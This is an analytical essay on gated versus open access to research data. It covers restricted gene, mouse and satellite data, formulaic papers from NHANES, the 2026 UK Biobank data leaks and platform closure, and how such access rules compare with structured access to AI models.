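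Restrictions might still be worthwhile if they encouraged people to create new mice. Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice after the agreements, which is some evidence against this argument in the case of mice. The finding does not carry over to health records, because a volunteer has much more reason to care who uses her medical history than a scientist has to care who uses a mouse he made. She might refuse to give her history to UK Biobank if she knew anyone could download it.

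The main weakness is that citations for the two groups of mice might have diverged anyway. Cre-lox mice were a powerful tool, so interest in them could have been growing faster than interest in other mice for purely scientific reasons. Citations are also an indirect measure of use, because a scientist can cite a paper about a mouse without using the mouse.

### Satellite images

NASA's Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth since 1972. In 1985 the US government handed the program to a private operator, which charged $4,400 per image and prohibited buyers from sharing. When the government took it back in 1995, the price fell to $2,500 and scientists could pass images to each other for free.

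Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, studied about 24,000 publications that used or mentioned Landsat. The number of these publications grew quickly before 1985, stalled under the private operator and grew strongly again after 1995. Other publications in earth and environmental science showed no such break.

To separate the effect of access from other trends, the study divided the Earth into the blocks that Landsat photographs, each about 115 miles across. By 1985, some blocks had many good images and others had few, because of clouds and technical faults. Cheaper images should help research most on the blocks with many good images. After 1995, the number of papers on those blocks rose by a factor of three relative to the others. The average block appeared in only 0.15 papers a year, so the absolute increase was small.

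The number of highly cited papers rose even more, sixfold from an average of about one per block every 500 years, so easier access did not just add weak papers. Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions gained disproportionately, and newcomers tended to study neglected regions near their homes and introduce new topics.

Price and contract terms changed in the same year, so the study cannot separate their effects. Sharing images probably mattered a great deal. The average study covers three places and needs at least two images of each to measure change, or six in total. Six images would have cost $26,400 under the private operator and $15,000 after 1995. If ten labs shared one set at the later price, each would pay $1,500, which is 94% less than $26,400. The lower price alone accounts for less than half of that reduction.

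In 2008, the US Geological Survey made its Landsat images free online. Scientists could already share the images, so this change comes closer to a test of price. *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* reports that downloads then rose substantially and scientific use expanded quickly. But online delivery also made the images easier to get, and many downloads never lead to a paper.

Another weakness of the comparison between blocks is that researchers may have been unable to study the poorly covered ones at any price, which would make those blocks a bad guide to what would have happened elsewhere. The results were similar when the comparison group included only blocks with at least five images. As with the genes, some research may also have moved from one place to another without adding to the total.

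### Fees, contract terms and vetting

The three studies cover different combinations of restrictions.

| Study | Fees | Contract terms | Vetting of projects | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Free to view, but institutions paid for the data | No redistribution, and a licence for commercial use | None for academics | 20–30% less research on restricted genes |
| Murray and colleagues | Not separated from other access costs | Limits on academic use, later loosened | Not tested separately | 20–40% more citations after loosening |
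| Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan | $4,400 per image, cut to $2,500 | Sharing banned, then allowed | Not tested | Papers on well-covered areas up threefold, relative to others |

The Celera study is the most informative of the three about contract terms, because academics could use the data without paying. Celera's ban on redistribution also resembles the limits on sharing at dbGaP and UK Biobank.

The table has no estimate for the effect of vetting. Vetting probably reduces research further through waits, refusals and eligibility rules. However, its effect may not simply add to that of fees and contract terms, because fees may already have put off some of the researchers it would deter.

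Celera's restrictions could look more harmful than those on gated health data because scientists could avoid its contract by waiting. Scientists knew in 2001 that the public project would soon release the same sequences. Nobody expects a similar release of UK Biobank participants' records, so researchers who need them have more reason to apply. On the other hand, Celera did not make academics write a proposal or wait months for a decision.

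### Open and gated health datasets

A closer comparison would follow similar biomedical datasets under different access rules, or the open and controlled parts of one project. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a rough comparison. The researchers used OpenAlex, a large index of academic publications, to count articles that named any of 36 health and biomedical datasets in the title or abstract. They were looking for signs of mass-produced research, but their counts also show how use of open and gated datasets has changed.

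The number of papers using gated data grew faster than the number using open data. Spick and colleagues describe how users get access to each dataset. Without the five datasets they excluded from further analysis, the median growth in papers from 2022 to 2025 was 2.1-fold for the 11 datasets that require an application, credentials or an institutional licence, and 1.2-fold for the 17 that are openly available. Three others require only registration, and the number of papers using them barely grew.

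This does not mean that gates increase research. Some of the gated collections are newer or still adding data, while several open ones date from projects that finished years ago. Growth also doesn't measure the level of use. A gated dataset could go from 10 papers to 20 and still produce far fewer than it would if it were open.

The genetic datasets illustrate the problem. The number of papers naming dbGaP increased 1.9-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for the openly available 1000 Genomes Project and 1.1-fold for gnomAD, an open database of genetic variants. But the dbGaP archive keeps receiving new studies, so it held more of them in 2025 than in 2022. Authors may also name the heart study they used without mentioning dbGaP, and the count misses those papers.

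The list includes three major brain research datasets that all require an application. The number of papers using the Human Connectome Project did not grow, while the number using the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative increased 1.3-fold and the number using the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study increased 2.1-fold. Datasets with broadly similar gates can therefore have quite different trends, so comparing one open dataset with one gated dataset would show little about the gate's effect.

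### Mass-produced papers from an open survey

Counting papers gives careful and worthless studies equal weight, so it favours open data if free access makes worthless papers easier to produce. There is good evidence that free access can do this.

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a US government survey that aims to recruit about 10,000 people every two years. It combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. Anyone can download the results, and free software can load them straight into an analysis program. The latest survey has over 700 variables, which can form about 245,000 pairs. Even if no pairs were related, a conventional statistical test would flag around 12,000 of them as related by chance.

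Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for NHANES papers that linked a single factor to a single health condition. They found an average of 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Their search was narrow, so the true number is probably higher.

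Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers. Each reported a statistically significant link with a different factor, such as vitamin D, blood pressure or physical activity. None corrected for other teams' tests of other factors in the same survey. Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction to the 28 results together, and 15 were no longer significant.

The correction starts from each result's p-value, the probability of seeing a link at least that strong by chance if none exists. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and multiplies each p-value by the number of tests divided by the rank. It then multiplies by about 3.9, the value for 28 tests, because the factors may be related to one another. For example, the link between muscle mass and depression had a p-value of 0.008 and ranked 15th. The corrected value is 0.008 × 28/15 × 3.9, or about 0.059, which is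 slightly above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

A result that fails the correction may still be true, but the evidence for it is weaker than originally claimed. The correction may also be too lenient, because it accounts for only the 28 published links. If researchers tested another hundred factors without publishing the results, it should be much stricter.

The study also found signs that researchers picked convenient parts of the data. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, 10 used only some of the available years. Two of those 10 examined diabetes, one with data from 2003–2018 and the other with data from 2017–2020, although data existed from 1999 to 2020. Researchers who can choose the years freely have more chances to find a significant result.

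Suchak and colleagues suspect that some of the growth comes from paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fabricated manuscripts, but they do not attribute any particular paper to a mill. AI tools can speed up the analysis and the writing, and an individual with the same tools could produce the same kind of work.

### Did gates prevent the same surge?

Vetting does not appear to have protected UK Biobank from the surge in such papers. Papers naming UK Biobank increased 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025, almost the same as the 2.4-fold increase for NHANES. Spick and colleagues projected each dataset's 2014–2022 trend forward, and UK Biobank was one of nine datasets whose 2025 count exceeded the upper limit of the forecast.

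Rapid growth alone is weak evidence of poor quality, so the researchers also checked whether titles had become more alike. The table shows six of the nine datasets. The last column gives the largest increase for any word other than the dataset's name.

| Dataset | Access | Growth in papers, 2022–2025 | Share of titles using the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES | Open | 2.4-fold | "association", from 26% to 41% |
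| CDC WONDER (US public health statistics) | Open | 17.4-fold | "trends", from 20% to 69% |
| FinnGen (Finnish genetic data) | Application, but open summary files | 5.5-fold | "causal", from 17% to 31% |
| CHARLS (a survey of ageing in China) | Application | 2.9-fold | "association", from 16% to 28% |
| MIMIC (intensive-care records) | Credentials | 2.3-fold | "database", from 10% to 24% |
| UK Biobank | Application, but open summary files | 2.3-fold | "risk", from 28.5% to 32.5% |

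UK Biobank papers show the weakest sign of formulaic writing. Their largest change in the use of any word was 4 percentage points, compared with 15 for NHANES papers. In the control group, papers about genomics in general, no word changed by more than 2.5 points. UK Biobank also released new data during these years, which would increase the number of good papers too.

Spick and colleagues treat a shift in authorship toward China as a further warning sign. Papers with a Chinese affiliation rose 3.4-fold for UK Biobank and 4.7-fold for NHANES. The shift alone is poor evidence about quality, because research in China has been expanding and UK Biobank's funders had encouraged Chinese scientists to apply. The estimate also depends on the method. An earlier preprint of the study, which used a different index and years and covered only five flagged datasets, reported 9.5-fold growth for China and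 1.2-fold for the rest of the world, compared with 4.2-fold and 1.9-fold in the published version.

#### The ungated part of UK Biobank

Many of the suspicious UK Biobank papers were probably written without gated access. Spick and colleagues say that the studies typically used the open summary statistics on genetic variants. Researchers can use these statistics for two-sample Mendelian randomisation, which treats genetic variants as stand-ins for something like high cholesterol and tests whether they also predict a disease. The variants' links to cholesterol and to the disease come from different sets of published results. A researcher can do this analysis in software without seeing any participant's record.

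*Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* describes the spread of low-quality papers of this kind based on UK Biobank data, and points out that UK Biobank is not strictly open. Access to the summary files, however, is effectively open. The surge in these papers therefore shows that vetting access to individual records does not control what people do with results that approved users have published, not that UK Biobank's vetting failed.

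CHARLS and MIMIC are better evidence that a gate can fail to prevent formulaic work. Neither has a public interface for automated downloads, and users must apply for access or have credentials. Yet the titles of papers using these datasets changed almost as much as those of NHANES papers. Checking users' identities may do little to stop them from running the same analysis repeatedly.

Project review at dbGaP and UK Biobank would not necessarily stop a team from getting one sensible project approved and then publishing dozens of thin papers from it. dbGaP's committees do not judge scientific merit, and UK Biobank accepts exploratory projects.

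#### What a gate could still do

The better argument for gated access is that it leaves a record of each project. UK Biobank gives every project an application number and publishes an outline of its aims. A journal editor who receives a paper on vitamin D and depression can therefore check whether the authors had approval to study either topic. Suchak and colleagues recommend that providers of open data also issue account numbers and require authors to include them in their papers. This would require a register of users, but nobody would have to approve their projects.

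Spick and colleagues go further and recommend controlled access and compulsory preregistration, in which researchers file their analysis plan before they begin. Preregistration would be a greater obstacle than controlled access to someone who wants to test 700 variables and publish only the significant results. Journals could require it for open data too, but researchers who already have the data could run the analysis first and file the plan afterwards. A data holder can prevent that by releasing the data only after receiving the plan.

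Open access can also harm honest users if others abuse it. Some publishers now discourage submissions based on open health datasets, so a careful NHANES study may be rejected because other papers misused the data. But open access also lets anyone who doubts an NHANES result download the data and repeat the analysis. Maupin, Spick and Geifman, in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, call openness both a bulwark against misconduct and a source of risk.

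### Which costs are established

Excluding poor papers can raise the share of open release's benefit that a gate preserves. In the hospital scans example, the gate preserved 35 of the 95 extra studies a year that open release would have brought, or 37%. If 30 of the 100 open studies were worthless and all the other studies in the example were sound, the share would rise to 35 / 65, or about 54%. Nobody has measured the real proportion of worthless studies. Papers above the forecast trend made up half of the 2025 output from Spick and colleagues' nine datasets, but this doesn't give the proportion, because some of those papers are good and some used gated data.

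It is well established that gates take up researchers' time and money. Researchers can download NHANES without waiting 15 weeks, finding a signing official or paying for a secure system. The evidence that fees and restrictive terms reduce research on the material they cover is also strong, because it comes from three fields. Landsat and the engineered mice are also good evidence that such restrictions keep out newcomers and narrow the range of topics.

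Any estimate of how many papers dbGaP, UK Biobank and the census centers lose by not being open is an inference. Estimates from other fields range from a 20% shortfall to a threefold difference, and they come from materials without participants to protect. The separate effect of vetting is even less certain. Some loss is reasonable to expect, since the rules already exclude some researchers. But a figure such as Celera's 20–30% cannot simply be applied to a health repository, where the restrictions are heavier and the data are harder to replace.

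## The UK Biobank leaks and the closure of 2026

UK Biobank lost control of participants' records in two ways. Researchers accidentally published some of them along with their code. Then, in April 2026, sellers advertised records on a Chinese marketplace after people with borrowed logins had taken data from UK Biobank's platform. UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April, and in mid-November it was still working to restore researchers' access.

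### Participant records in public code

Many researchers publish their analysis code on GitHub, a code-sharing website. A researcher who keeps a downloaded data file alongside the code can accidentally upload the data too. Anyone can then copy the file, and UK Biobank may never know who did.

In March 2026 the Guardian reported that this had happened repeatedly, according to Help Net Security's *500,000 UK volunteers' medical data listed for sale on Alibaba* (2026). UK Biobank does not dispute this. Its board set up an Oversight Committee after the April leaks, and in the committee's report, UK Biobank (2026) calls such postings the most common form of careless use and says it actively pursues them. The report does not give their number. medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records, claims in its *consolidated biobank questions* (2026) that UK Biobank has admitted losing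 control of the dataset and has no effective way to contact the researchers who published patients' records.

The Guardian also gave an example of re-identification. UK Biobank responds that the participant had cooperated, and that it knows of no case of anyone identifying a participant without such help. The example therefore shows that someone with enough information about a person can find their record, but not how easily a stranger could get that information.

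A few facts may be enough to identify someone's record. Suppose 8,000 records match a woman's sex and year of birth, and one in 4,000 of those people had the same operation as her in the same month. Only two records would fit. If she had also mentioned a second illness on social media, that would probably show which record was hers.

UK Biobank makes it harder to identify participants by withholding exact dates of birth, rare occupations and doctors' free-text notes. It provides location only on request, usually as a one-kilometre square. But the absence of known cases is weak reassurance, since anyone who identified a participant for a bad purpose would have little reason to report it. The committee found a lack of hard evidence on the risk and recommended outside research, which should also consider what newer AI models make possible.

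### An anonymous tip

On 14 April 2026, an unnamed researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most listings offered openly available summary statistics or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer participants' records.

UK Biobank traced all three listings to approved projects. It identified the source of one from the participant identification numbers visible in a seller's screenshot, because those numbers differ between projects.

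| Approved project | What the listing offered | How the data got out, according to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | Records described as covering all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's account |
| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, with China-Japan Union Hospital | Code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of records | No explanation so far |
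| Tongji Hospital | Records with some health outcomes | A temporary employee who was not registered on the project used a registered researcher's account |

In the second case, the lead researcher at Chao-Yang contacted the seller and concluded that the dataset on offer was not the one their project had received. UK Biobank analysed a copy and traced it to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. But the numbers in the listing's screenshot belonged to the Chao-Yang project, and nobody has explained how the seller got them. UK Biobank banned all four hospitals in the table but may reconsider the two involved in this case.

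A second anonymous message, on 25 April, accused MUMDATA, a Chinese data-analysis and training platform, of using participants' records without permission. UK Biobank linked a screenshot in MUMDATA's training materials to a project at Soochow University, but could not conclusively link the sample dataset it received to any particular project.

Much of this account comes from the hospitals, and the committee says UK Biobank had little chance to verify it. The belief that nobody bought the data is also hard to check. In *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, the technology minister, Murray (2026), said the vendor did not think anyone had bought the data before the listings came down. But Xianyu cannot deliver data files, so sellers have to send them some other way and could arrange payment elsewhere too. A contractor working for UK Biobank did obtain records linked to the Tongji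 listing, so at least one seller was able to supply them.

### The missing output check

By the end of August 2024, UK Biobank had marked the data files it supplied on the platform as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download files they had created themselves, because they needed tables and figures for their papers. UK Biobank believes the people behind the leaks modified the participant data and exported them this way.

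In the simplest version, a user opens a protected table, deletes one column and saves the rest as a new file. The new file still has a row for every participant but looks like the user's own work. The contract and the compulsory training prohibited this, but no person or program inspected the file before it left.

UK Biobank describes its access system using the Five Safes. It lists its review of researchers' publications under "safe outputs", whereas a census center inspects the files researchers want to take out. A reviewer cannot tell from a published paper whether someone on the project also exported half a million records.

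Stricter vetting of projects would probably not have prevented the two cases that the hospitals explained. UK Biobank had approved the projects and checked the registered researchers, but the people who reportedly exported the data were not registered. An output check could have blocked the files regardless of who was logged in.

Monitoring did not make up for the missing check. The company that runs the platform looks for suspicious activity, including unusual downloads, but can only flag it afterwards. UK Biobank also searches for participants' data online, but did not find the listings this way. An independent risk expert who advised the committee concluded that UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales without the tip.

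#### A gap UK Biobank knew about

UK Biobank had been planning an output check for more than a year. In the second half of 2024, Wellcome gave it a grant to help develop one. In April 2025, UK Biobank (2025) told potential suppliers that it wanted a more secure data environment. By 12 February 2026, it was seeking a partner to build the software that would decide which files could leave, according to UK Biobank's *“Airlock” Output Checking System* (2026).

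UK Biobank had also agreed with NHS England and the government in 2025 to keep records from family doctors off the platform until the check was in place. All three therefore considered the existing controls inadequate for those records, while researchers kept using hospital diagnoses and other health data under the same controls.

The main reason for the delay was the volume of exports. UK Biobank estimated that checking every export by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it chose to develop an automated system instead. A temporary manual check in 2024 or 2025 would have been expensive and slowed researchers down, but it would probably have disrupted research less than closing the whole platform did.

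### How two weeks became more than six months

UK Biobank told the government about the listings on Monday 20 April. Ministers asked it to pause access until it had a technical way to stop participants' data from leaving the platform.

At 10:45 on 23 April, staff began shutting down the platform so that it would be closed before Murray spoke in the House of Commons. The shutdown cut off every analysis still running. At 12:15, UK Biobank told 28,582 researchers by email that it expected the platform to be available again in early May.

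The Oversight Committee later called that date unrealistic, and UK Biobank revised it several times. After the committee's report came out, Collins's *A message for researchers* promised a detailed timetable during June. A later message, *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), announced a phased return from September. On 14 September a user was still asking whether researchers could at least resume their analyses.

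On 22 October, Collins announced that an outside security firm had confirmed the platform met its security requirements, but that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report of 13 November, described the reopening as still in the future.

| Date in 2026 | What UK Biobank told researchers |
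|---|---|
| 23 April | The platform should be back in the first part of May |
| 14 May | News of a timetable will follow in early June |
| June | A detailed timetable will follow later in the month |
| Summer | Researchers will return in phases from September |
| 22 October | The platform is secure but needs outside approval |
| Mid-November | Existing projects come first, and new applications should reopen in late 2026 |

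By December, users were at least preparing to return. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for an event on 16 December, promises an update from a UK Biobank staff member on the dataset's "staged reopening". It does not say whether anyone at Manchester had regained access.

Researchers were still locked out of the platform on 22 October, 182 days after it closed. By 13 November the closure had reached 204 days. Anyone still waiting on the day of the Manchester meeting would have been without access for 237 days.

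New applicants face a longer delay. In mid-November, UK Biobank was not accepting applications for new projects. If applications reopen at the end of December, a researcher who had planned to apply on the day the platform closed will have waited 36 weeks to submit the form. If the process then takes the usual 15 weeks, she will get the data almost a year after she had planned to apply.

UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists three conditions, besides the software being ready, that had to be met before existing users could return. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the public bodies that supply health records had to agree, and each project and institution had to be up to date with training, annual reports and the deletion of old data. Under the last condition, a researcher who had followed every rule could be kept out because a colleague at the same university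 had not deleted an old dataset.

### Returning in stages

Under UK Biobank's plan, researchers will first be able to analyse data on the platform but not download results. Staff will then check exports by hand, with limited capacity. In the third stage, for which Collins gave a target of early 2027, an automated check should let researchers download all their results.

That target looks optimistic. According to the detailed schedule in the committee's report, the system that holds files for inspection would be ready in October or November 2026, but the AI software that decides which files can leave would not be in place until April to June 2027. Until then, people would have to check the exports, which UK Biobank has said would need more than 80 staff at full scale.

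The automated system has to distinguish a table of results from a disguised copy of the data. Participants' records will get out if it lets a copy through, and honest researchers will have to wait for a person to review their files if it flags real results by mistake. UK Biobank plans to use the software to sort files so that fewer need human review.

SC Media lists other new controls, including mandatory two-factor authentication, limits on data transfers and automatic logout after 15 minutes of inactivity. Two-factor authentication makes a stolen password less useful, but a registered researcher could still help a colleague log in.

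#### Copies outside the platform

The committee expects the output check to make another leak of this kind impossible. Even if the check works, it can stop only leaks from the platform. It cannot retrieve the copies that researchers downloaded before the rules changed.

Between 2012 and mid-2024, UK Biobank let more than 4,000 projects download data. About 1,200 of these were still running with downloaded data in April 2026. Around 200 institutions also have exemptions that let them keep downloading data under the newer rules, partly because the platform lacked tools for some kinds of image analysis.

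About 700 institutions whose contracts have ended have not confirmed that they deleted their data. Some may have deleted it and ignored the reminders, but UK Biobank cannot tell which. The committee recommended audits, which the contract already allows. Making access depend on deletion gives institutions that want to use the data again a stronger reason to respond. SC Media reports that most researchers have complied, but some remain barred because they have not removed participants' data from private code repositories.

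### The cost to researchers

Researchers told UK Biobank that they had missed, or might miss, thesis deadlines, conference submissions and milestones for funded projects. By 7 May they had sent 97 enquiries about the incident and 1,182 on other subjects, and the total was about normal. UK Biobank's analysis found that researchers generally supported the suspension but were losing patience with the lack of a timeline.

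These enquiries show what kinds of harm the closure caused, but they are weak evidence of how much, because they cover only the first two weeks, when many researchers still expected to be back in May. Usage figures give a better idea of the scale. About 3,000 people a month used the platform in 2025, so a six-month closure removed roughly 18,000 person-months of access. The loss of research time was smaller, because monthly users do not spend the whole month on the platform, and some could write papers while they waited.

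UK Biobank waived storage charges and said it would extend all projects and any computing credits by six months. The extension would have outlasted the closure if UK Biobank had reopened in September as planned, but by 13 November the closure had lasted six months and three weeks. Extending a project also does not extend a doctoral student's stipend or a postdoc's contract.

Researchers with valid downloads could in principle keep working on their own computers, while those who had moved to the platform, as UK Biobank wanted, lost access overnight. In the short term, a hosted platform therefore gives researchers less secure access than a copy does, because the data holder can cut everyone off at once. The same power let UK Biobank stop further leaks from the platform within hours.

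New data are also late. UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) puts the next release in the first half of 2027. The delay affects every user, including those who were between analyses when the platform closed.

#### Why the papers do not show it yet

UK Biobank's publication count for 2026 will be a poor measure of the closure's effect. Researchers who lost access in April may already have finished their analyses, and papers can spend months in review. Most of the papers that the closure delayed or prevented would have appeared in 2027 or later, and projects that could not start in 2026 might not have produced any papers until 2028 or 2029.

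The lost research might not show up in a later count of papers. Papers that use only UK Biobank's open summary statistics, which remained available, have been increasing quickly. Other researchers will publish their planned work late, so a fall in one year may be followed by a rise in the next. Finding a permanent loss would require following projects for several years and recording which ones their teams abandoned.

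Projects with downloaded data could serve as a comparison group. If projects on the platform fall behind similar ones that could keep working, the gap would be evidence of how much the closure slowed research. The comparison would be imperfect because the projects with downloads are older and many were close to finishing.

### The cost to participants

By 22 May, 276 participants had asked to withdraw. UK Biobank had confirmed 158 of these withdrawals, 109 people were undecided or had yet to reply, and nine had changed their minds. The confirmed withdrawals amount to about one in 2,700 of the roughly 425,000 participants it could contact. Even if all 109 also withdrew, the share would be only about one in 1,600.

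Earlier press coverage of access by Chinese researchers led to 166 confirmed withdrawals, slightly more than this incident had led to by that date. Both totals are small relative to the size of the study.

UK Biobank's withdrawal figures are a poor measure of harm, however. A participant may be upset and still want the research to continue. Withdrawing also does not retrieve records that someone has already copied. The committee was also worried about people's willingness to join other health studies, which these figures do not measure.

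Many participants first heard about the leak in the news. UK Biobank started emailing participants five days after the minister's statement and sent the last letters on 7 May. The committee found that this delay was the biggest cause of dissatisfaction. Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health and care data in England, said she was "profoundly concerned" that the records had been found for sale.

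### What the committee and its critics concluded

The Oversight Committee apologised because UK Biobank "had not moved quickly enough" to police how researchers used the data. It made nine recommendations, including the output check, a dedicated security team and a full review of the application process. It also judged that the incident had been contained rapidly, since the listings were gone, no sales were confirmed and the records contained no names.

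That judgement is more favourable than the evidence allows. Removing a listing does not delete the seller's copy, and UK Biobank had to rely on the hospitals to confirm that they had deleted the data. The committee was also not fully independent. UK Biobank says that three committee members sat on the charity's board and two were external members of another of the charity's committees. The charity's general counsel, who had taken part in the response, was the committee's secretary.

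In March, before the sale listings came to light, medConfidential called for deep reform of UK Biobank's board and senior staff. Its *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) nevertheless says that a trustworthy version of the charity would have great value. medConfidential's *reply to smc exchange* (2026), written after the committee reported, goes further. It claims that the health records, questionnaires and summaries of genetic and protein data have "all leaked", and criticises the committee's report for not telling people so.

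The public evidence does not show that everything leaked. One seller claimed to have records for all 500,000 participants, but the screenshots UK Biobank saw contained only some of the data fields. The dataset UK Biobank's contractor obtained was also incomplete, and researchers could never download whole-genome sequences. But UK Biobank cannot rule out a wider leak, given how many copies it has handed out and how many institutions have not confirmed deletion.

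Other scientists thought the committee had struck the right balance. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, warned that treating every researcher as a risk would stifle the research, and praised UK Biobank for investing in a secure platform where analysis could continue. By mid-November, though, the platform had been shut for longer than UK Biobank had once planned, so the praise fits the platform's design better than researchers' experience of it in 2026.

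The government published its own guidance alongside the report. According to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), the guidance covers human genomic data and focuses on the Five Safes. UK Biobank used that framework before the leak, so the guidance will help only if data holders have to show that each control works.

### How often approved users break the rules

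The known rate of serious misuse is low, with three sale listings among some 5,000 projects, or about one in 1,700. But UK Biobank learned of the listings only because a stranger wrote in, so other cases may have gone unreported. Counting the accidental postings on GitHub would also raise the rate.

For comparison, dbGaP's GAIN committee recorded eight breaches through 2011, mostly procedural, equal to about 1% of the 749 requests it had approved. This record is reassuring for one committee, but it largely predates today's commercial market for data and the AI tools that researchers now use. NIH also let users download the data, so it would have had difficulty seeing what they did with their copies.

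Counting breaches also gives a late report the same weight as the export of 500,000 medical histories. When a data holder gives every project a large part of the same dataset, even a very low rate of misuse can expose nearly all the participants.

The census centers are better protected against leaks like UK Biobank's, because someone with a colleague's password would still have to enter a supervised facility and get the file past an official. That should make such leaks rarer, but estimating how rare would require the Census Bureau's own incident records.

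## How a dataset differs from an AI model

The record of dbGaP, UK Biobank and the census centers can inform AI policy only if gated models resemble gated data in the ways that matter for research. Several writers on AI have compared the two, mainly to borrow rules from data repositories or to warn about the repositories' mistakes. Predicting how much research a gated model would support requires a closer resemblance than those uses do.

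### Who has made the comparison

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) contrasted medical records with AI. A holder of personal medical data can disclose some facts and keep others private. He argued that partial disclosure works badly for a technology, because people either know too little to use it or know enough to use it for anything. His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. Its developers published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies, so it was unusable except to people who found a replacement for that code online, who then had the whole chatbot. Shevlane's solution was structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights. Hosted data platforms now handle records in a similar way, so the contrast is weaker than he made it.

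*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines what access researchers need, based on 66 papers on AI safety and interviews with 12 AI researchers.

Two proposals from 2026 borrow from the access controls used for health data. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, discuss AI tools trained on biological data, including some that could help someone design a more dangerous virus. They cite the access rules for human genome data as a precedent and suggest learning from UK Biobank's screening procedures. One of their interviewees described such a tool as a condensed form of its training data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, apply the Five Safes to the data used to train such tools. They treat NIH's data access committees partly as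 a warning, because their decisions can take months and are difficult or impossible to appeal.

The argument about productivity is that vetted researchers do a lot of good work with gated data, so they would also do it with gated models. It relies on six premises:

- Each way of giving researchers access to a model has a counterpart among data repositories.
- Both kinds of gate guard against similar harms, so similar vetting will do.
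- Whoever runs the gate has no stake in what the research finds.
- The material stays useful for long enough that researchers can afford to wait some months.
- Researchers want to analyse the material, not change it or build on it.
- Researchers cannot easily get a substitute elsewhere.

None of these premises is wholly true of AI models. But some of the differences mean that gating a model harms science less than gating a dataset does, so a false premise does not always weaken the case for gating.

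### Matching the forms of access

Downloading a model's weights under contract resembles using dbGaP, because in both cases the holder relies on the researcher's agreement once she has the files. But a data repository can first remove names and other sensitive details, and the remaining data still support most research. Removing only the dangerous part of a model is harder. OpenAI initially released only smaller versions of its GPT-2 language model, and Shevlane notes that these were generally less capable, not just worse at producing fake news.

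A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life, excluded viruses that infect humans, and the model performed poorly on those viruses as a result. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then trained it further on human-infecting viruses, and its predictions improved, including predictions of which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. This further training resembles re-identification, because both restore what the holder removed.

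Using a model through an interface resembles working on a hosted platform, because the holder keeps the material, can monitor its use and can withdraw access. But a UK Biobank user can open individual records and run her own code on them, while someone who sends questions to a model never sees its weights. An ordinary interface is more like a statistics office that answers requests for tables. The "research API" that Bucknall and Trager recommend is closer to a hosted platform, because researchers could also use it to fine-tune the model and see the probabilities behind its answers.

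Output checks also differ. On a data platform, a reviewer checks the files researchers want to export for participants' records. With a model, researchers need the answers themselves, but someone who collects enough of them can train an imitation of the model. Checking answers one at a time would miss this, just as checking census tables one at a time would miss what overlapping tables reveal together. A developer can limit how many questions each user asks, but honest researchers may need a great many answers to get statistically reliable results.

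An interface can reduce the need for vetting. Carter and Butchello sort biological tools into four risk levels and propose lighter checks for people who use a tool through an interface than for those who download it. For a tool at the third level, a researcher who wants the weights would have to prove her identity, show a link to the scientific community and give a reason. To use the interface, she would need only a working email address or phone number and a suitable affiliation.

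Inspecting weights at a secure site resembles working in a census center. Shevlane also suggests a remote version, in which the developer runs a researcher's program on the model's internals and returns the results. A census official can check how many firms a figure covers, but deciding which results about a model's internals are safe to release is harder. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that outsiders could map parts of a model without seeing the underlying numbers. Another thought any such arrangement would reveal a lot about the model's design.

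Secure sites for AI would also need far more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues say that secure environments have worked at scale for health data, but not for training large AI models. They list DNAnexus, which runs UK Biobank's platform, among their examples of environments that release only checked results. Two months after they posted their paper, UK Biobank learned that people had apparently taken records off that platform in files nobody had inspected. A developer that copies the design should therefore test its output checks before relying on them.

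### Protecting participants and preventing misuse

Restricting access to a dataset mainly protects the people it describes, while restricting access to a model mainly guards against misuse. These purposes overlap when a model has memorised personal records, which is why NIH restricts generative models trained on dbGaP data.

A dbGaP committee can compare a proposed project with the terms participants agreed to. A committee that controls access to a model usually has no such terms and must predict whether the applicant will misuse it. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US rules on dangerous biological research for asking scientists to make similar predictions under vague standards. Vague standards tend to make decisions slow and inconsistent, so restricting access to a model would hinder science more than restricting access to a dataset.

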